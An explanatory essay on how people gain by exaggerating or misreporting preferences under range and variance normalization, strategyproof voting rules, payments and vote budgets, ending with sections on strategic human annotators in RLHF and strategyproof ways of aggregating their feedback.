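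Scales with a baseline have the same weakness. According to a comment on *best utility normalisation method to date*, lying doesn't help anyone under a random dictator, but can help under a scale that uses the random dictator as its baseline. In the grant example, that scale is the same as max-mean, so Ana's lie works under it too. In bargaining, people can gain by hiding how badly they need an agreement. When building nothing would leave Ana at −50, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her an expected utility of 32, but she gets 47 if she convinces the town that her fallback is 0.

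### All-or-nothing scores

Under range normalization, other residents may respond to Ben's lie. Suppose the town breaks ties by lot. Ana gets nothing from the library, so she reports the pool as 100, which ties the pool with the library at 2.00. Cleo gets nothing from the pool, so she reports the park as 100, which ties all three projects.

Residents of a large town have reason to give each project a score of 0 or 1, even if they don't know how others will vote. One person's scores can change the result only if two projects are nearly tied. Raising the library's score by 0.01 adds about the same small amount to its chance of winning whether the score was 0.55 or 0.95. So if one such increase is worth making, they all are, and the best score for the library is 1; otherwise it is 0.

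When all pairs of projects are equally likely to be close, a resident should give 1 to every project they like more than their own average and 0 to the rest. Ben likes the library more than his average of 51.7, so he gives it 1. Cleo likes the park more than her average of 53.3, so she also gives it 1. Ana likes the pool less than her average of 36.7, so she gives it 0. In a post that Habryka (2020) excerpted in *Comparing Utilities*, Abram Demski concludes that strategic voters turn range voting into approval voting, in which people can only approve or disapprove of each option.

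In small groups, a score between 0 and 1 can be better than either extreme. Suppose Ben thinks Ana is equally likely to give the pool 0.10 or 0.80. If he gives the library 0.70, the library beats the park when Ana gives the pool 0.10, and the pool wins when she gives it 0.80, so he expects 77.5 points. If he gives the library 1, it wins in both cases and he gets 55 points. If he gives it 0, the park wins when Ana gives the pool 0.10, and he expects 50 points.

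Exaggeration can sometimes be good for the group. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that strategic voting is beneficial if we judge the results by the voters' utilities. The approval votes above show how this could happen. If each resident could vote only for their favourite, all three projects would tie. With approval votes, the park and the library get two each and the pool, which has the lowest total utility, gets one. However, Lehtinen's argument relies on comparing voters' utilities, so we can't use it to choose a scale for them.

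### When variance normalization rewards honesty

Under variance normalization, someone who knows nothing about how others will vote does best by reporting their preferences honestly. As in the voting argument in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, their chance of reversing the order of two options is proportional to the gap between the scores they report. But the benefit of a reversal depends on the gap between their true scores, so we can measure the value of a report by multiplying the two gaps for each pair of options and adding up the products.

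If Ana is honest, her normalized gaps are 2.22, 2.00 and 0.22, and the sum is

2.22 × 100 + 2.00 × 90 + 0.22 × 10 ≈ 405.

If she reports the pool as 50, it is

2.45 × 100 + 1.22 × 90 + 1.22 × 10 ≈ 367.

By lying, she gains influence over the choice between the park and the library but loses too much influence over the choice between the park and the pool. When every report must have the same variance, the sum is always largest if the reported scores are a straight-line function of the true ones. If reports only have to stay between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when every score is either 0 or 1.

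Ana's lie worked in the table because she knew that the park and the library were nearly tied. Real voters often have similar information from polls, past votes or conversations. The town could give more weight to likely close contests when it calculates the variance, but that works only if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Demski also gives shared beliefs about the probabilities of outcomes as the condition for honesty, but reports a warning from the voting theorist Jameson Quinn that this is far from true in practice. Quinn thinks the strategic voting that variance normalization encourages is particularly harmful. Demski didn't fully follow Quinn's reasons, but came to think that range normalization was probably better in practice, since approval voting is a fairly good method.

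### Changing the preferences themselves

Demski points out that even with a perfect lie detector, people would have a reason to change their preferences instead of their reports. Under range normalization, Ben would benefit from making himself love the library as much as the pool. He could then truthfully report 100 for both, and the library would win. He would still gain 55 points by his present preferences.

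Demski suggests that political outrage and black-and-white thinking may be real examples of this. People who regard every option as either wonderful or terrible have as much influence as range normalization allows. Variance normalization penalizes such extremes, but Ana would still gain by developing a moderate liking for the pool. She wouldn't be lying, so the council would have no false report to correct. People may not be able to change their tastes much at will, but they may not need to do it deliberately if political groups that encourage extreme views win more often.

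### Dividing goods when everyone lies

*Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) studies what happens when people divide goods by relative utilitarianism and everyone reports their preferences strategically. They may report any utility function that rises with what they get and in which each extra unit adds no more than the one before. In one possible equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own report, the result is the same as in a market where everyone starts with an equal income. Sobel also gives conditions under which every equilibrium without randomization has a result of this kind.

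Suppose money is the only good, and Lena and Mo have £90,000 to share. Lena is neutral about risk, while Mo's utility is proportional to the square root of his money. If both are honest, relative utilitarianism gives Lena £67,500 and Mo £22,500. If each instead claims that the first £45,000 gives them all their possible utility and any more adds nothing, they get £45,000 each. Lena can't then get more by changing her claim. She would have to claim that each pound above £45,000 is worth at least 1/45,000 of her utility range, but earlier pounds can't be worth less than later ones, so the first £45,000 would already use up the whole range.

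Many people would call the result fair, but the difference between Lena's and Mo's utilities has no effect on it. A town that wanted equal shares could have divided the money equally without asking anyone for a utility function.

### How well an honest rule can do

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by lying. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if there are at least three options, any of them could win and the rule doesn't use chance, a strategyproof rule must always choose one particular person's favourite. A weaker requirement is that voters don't *expect* to gain from lying, given their beliefs about other people's votes. Halpern, Li and Procaccia (2023) explain that for ranked votes the impossibility remains if voters believe that other people's rankings are independent draws from a fixed distribution. They think voters could quite reasonably believe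 instead that votes are correlated, and they study beliefs of that kind.

Using lotteries and asking how strongly people prefer each option helps less than we might hope. In 1980, Aanund Hylland considered rules that turn people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities into a lottery over three or more options. If such a rule is strategyproof and always chooses everyone's favourite option when they share one, it must be a random dictatorship, which selects one person at random, with fixed probabilities, and chooses that person's favourite. In the grant example, Ben's 55 for the library would have no effect on the lottery. If each of the three residents had an equal chance of being selected, the expected total would be 142 points, compared with 160 for the park.

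Other rules are possible if we don't insist on choosing a unanimous favourite. Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed one for three options, the quadratic lottery. The town picks a resident at random and asks for their score *a* for their second choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then chooses their first, second and third choices with probabilities

(4 − *a*²)/6, (1 + 2*a*)/6 and (1 − *a*)²/6.

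If Ben honestly reports 0.55, the pool has a 62% chance, the library 35% and the park 3%, so his expected score is 0.81. If he reports 1, the pool and the library each have a 50% chance and his expected score falls to 0.78. Exaggerating his liking for the library takes too much probability away from the pool. But the town has to be willing to build the park 3% of the time even if everyone agrees with Ben.

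*Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) calculates how much of the highest possible total of range-normalized utilities a voting rule can guarantee if no voter can gain by misreporting. With two options, majority voting guarantees all of it. The table gives the worst cases for three options and many voters.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the highest total |
|---|---|
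| Choose an option at random | 33% |
| Random dictatorship | About 50% |
| Best honest rule that uses only rankings | Between 61.6% and 64.1% |
| Mixture of random dictatorship and the quadratic lottery | More than 66% |

They also prove that no honest rule can guarantee 94% of the highest total. The guarantees get worse as the number of options *m* grows. One honest rule ensures at least 0.37/*m*^(3/4) of the highest total, which is only 0.037% with 10,000 options. These are worst cases, but random dictatorship achieves 89% of the highest total in the grant example. The calculations treat each person's range as equally important, so they measure the loss from requiring honesty on a scale that someone still has to justify.

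### Charging people for their influence

The town can do better if it can charge people. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays for the loss that their report causes to everyone else. Suppose a point is worth £1 to each resident. If everyone is honest, the park wins. Without Ana, the town would choose the library, which is worth £155 to the other two. The park is worth £60 to them, so Ana pays the £95 difference and ends up £5 better off. Cleo pays £10, because without her the pool would have won, and it is worth £10 more to Ana and Ben than the park. Ben pays nothing.

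If Ben reports the library as 100, it wins, but he has to pay £60 because the other two lose £60 by getting the library instead of the park. The library is worth only £55 to him, so the lie costs him £5.

The payments make honesty worthwhile without restricting the town to lotteries, but they require residents to state their preferences in money. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that the usual theory assumes everyone's values are already in dollars, which makes it natural to add them. With the incomes used earlier for Ana, Ben and Cleo, honest bids would favour the richer residents and make the library win instead of the park. Refunding the £105 the town would collect from Ana and Cleo could also give people a new reason to lie, if the refunds depend on their reports.

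Other payments reward answers that seem sincere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists several methods for questions with no known right answer, including the Bayesian truth serum. In this method, people give their own answer and predict other people's, and they are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This can motivate someone who cares mainly about the payment, but Ana, who would gain 100 points from a lie, might be happy to lose a £5 bonus.

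### A limited budget across many decisions

If the town has many decisions to make, it can also discourage exaggeration without charging money. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proposed in 2007 that people be required to report strong and weak preferences as often as they would be expected to hold them. If residents usually care strongly about half of all decisions, each resident must mark 10 out of 20 as important. Someone who marks a trivial decision as important then has one fewer mark for a decision that matters to them. As the number of similar, independent decisions grows, people can gain little by using their marks dishonestly, and the results approach those the town would reach if it knew everyone's preferences.

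The method needs an outside estimate of how often people have strong preferences. If Joan has more serious problems than other residents but the same number of marks, she can't report all of her problems. The town would need evidence that she needs more marks before giving them to her, and that would require the kind of comparison it was trying to avoid.

Quadratic voting gives people more choice over how strongly to vote. Casting *v* votes on a decision costs *v*² credits from a fixed budget. Suppose Ana has 100 credits, and her stakes are 8 in a bus lane and 6 in street lighting. If each vote has the same small chance of changing either result, she should cast 8 votes on the bus lane and 6 on the lighting, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits. If every vote cost one credit, she should spend all 100 on the bus lane. Under quadratic voting, each extra vote on a decision costs more than the last,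 so she has a reason to spread her votes in proportion to her stakes.

The reasoning and the weakness are the same as for variance normalization, which also limits the squares of people's scores. If Ana knows that the lighting proposal will pass without her, she should use her whole budget on the bus lane, and her votes will wrongly suggest that she doesn't care about lighting. An equal budget also gives everyone the same total influence, however much they have at stake. Some versions let people buy votes with money, which lets those with more at stake buy more but also favours the rich.

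### Checking people's answers

A simpler precaution is to look for unreliable reports and remove them. Developers use the judgements of people called annotators to train language models. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these judgements don't express a genuine preference, because annotators make up an opinion on the spot or interpret the question differently. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

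So the decision about whom to exclude can matter as much as the choice of scale. The inconsistent annotators may have been careless, but some may have found the questions hard, and excluding them gives more influence to people with firm opinions. Consistency checks also do little to stop strategic lies, since Ben can rate the library 100 every time anyone asks.

Developers sometimes test annotators with questions whose answers they already know. *Users as Annotators* (2025) explains that this isn't feasible when the feedback comes from ordinary, anonymous users. It instead uses differences in performance between models to estimate the quality of each user's feedback and filters or weights the feedback accordingly. This method may identify inattentive users, but it could also reduce the influence of someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's answers.

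### Annotators who want to influence a language model

Annotators may also care about how the finished model behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats them as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers. How much they can gain by lying depends on which method the developers use.

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the resulting model has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and answering as that person would. Suppose one of three annotators slightly prefers *x* to *y* and would honestly pick it 75% of the time. By always picking *x*, this annotator raises the probability that the random procedure gives *x* by about 8 percentage points. Once all annotators always pick the response they prefer, nobody can gain by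 exaggerating further, and the method is strategyproof. If all annotators also have the same chance of labelling every question, the method is a random dictatorship. The model then reflects how many people prefer each response, but not how strongly.

A method that estimates each annotator's utilities and adds them up uses more of this information, but also gives people more to gain by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can describe with two qualities, accuracy and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, while response B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. One annotator cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, A's total falls to 0.5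 and B wins. The first annotator's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one annotator can make the model almost as bad as possible by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also prove that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with *k* annotators can't guarantee more than 1/*k* of the highest possible welfare.

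One solution is to estimate how much weight each annotator gives to each feature and use the median. If three annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third annotator claims 900. The median can produce a poor result when a few people have much more at stake. With weights of −1, −1 and 9, the total is +7 but the median is −1, so the model avoids a feature that would be good on balance.

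Kleine Buening and colleagues also make the method cautious about uncertain estimates. They assume that developers can adjust the features independently of one another. If *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). The loss of average welfare is at most of the order of

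√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*),

leaving out logarithmic terms and factors for how well the comparisons cover the possible responses. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The method avoids payments, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many applications, but it may need a great deal of data.

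Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof ways to combine preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They show that developers can settle each question by a separate vote or use a random dictatorship. A random dictatorship is strategyproof whatever people's preferences are, while separate voting relies on the assumption that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many of the preferences that Hylland's theorem allows. Developers can also train a single model whose varied answers match the average effect of the random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developers like.

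In the worst case, a random dictatorship can lose almost all possible welfare, because it lets a majority with weak preferences override a few people with very strong ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues found smaller losses in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which considerations favoured an option and disagreed about how much those considerations mattered. But Wojtowicz and colleagues treated people's choices as sincere and again assumed that one unit of choice noise is worth the same to everyone.
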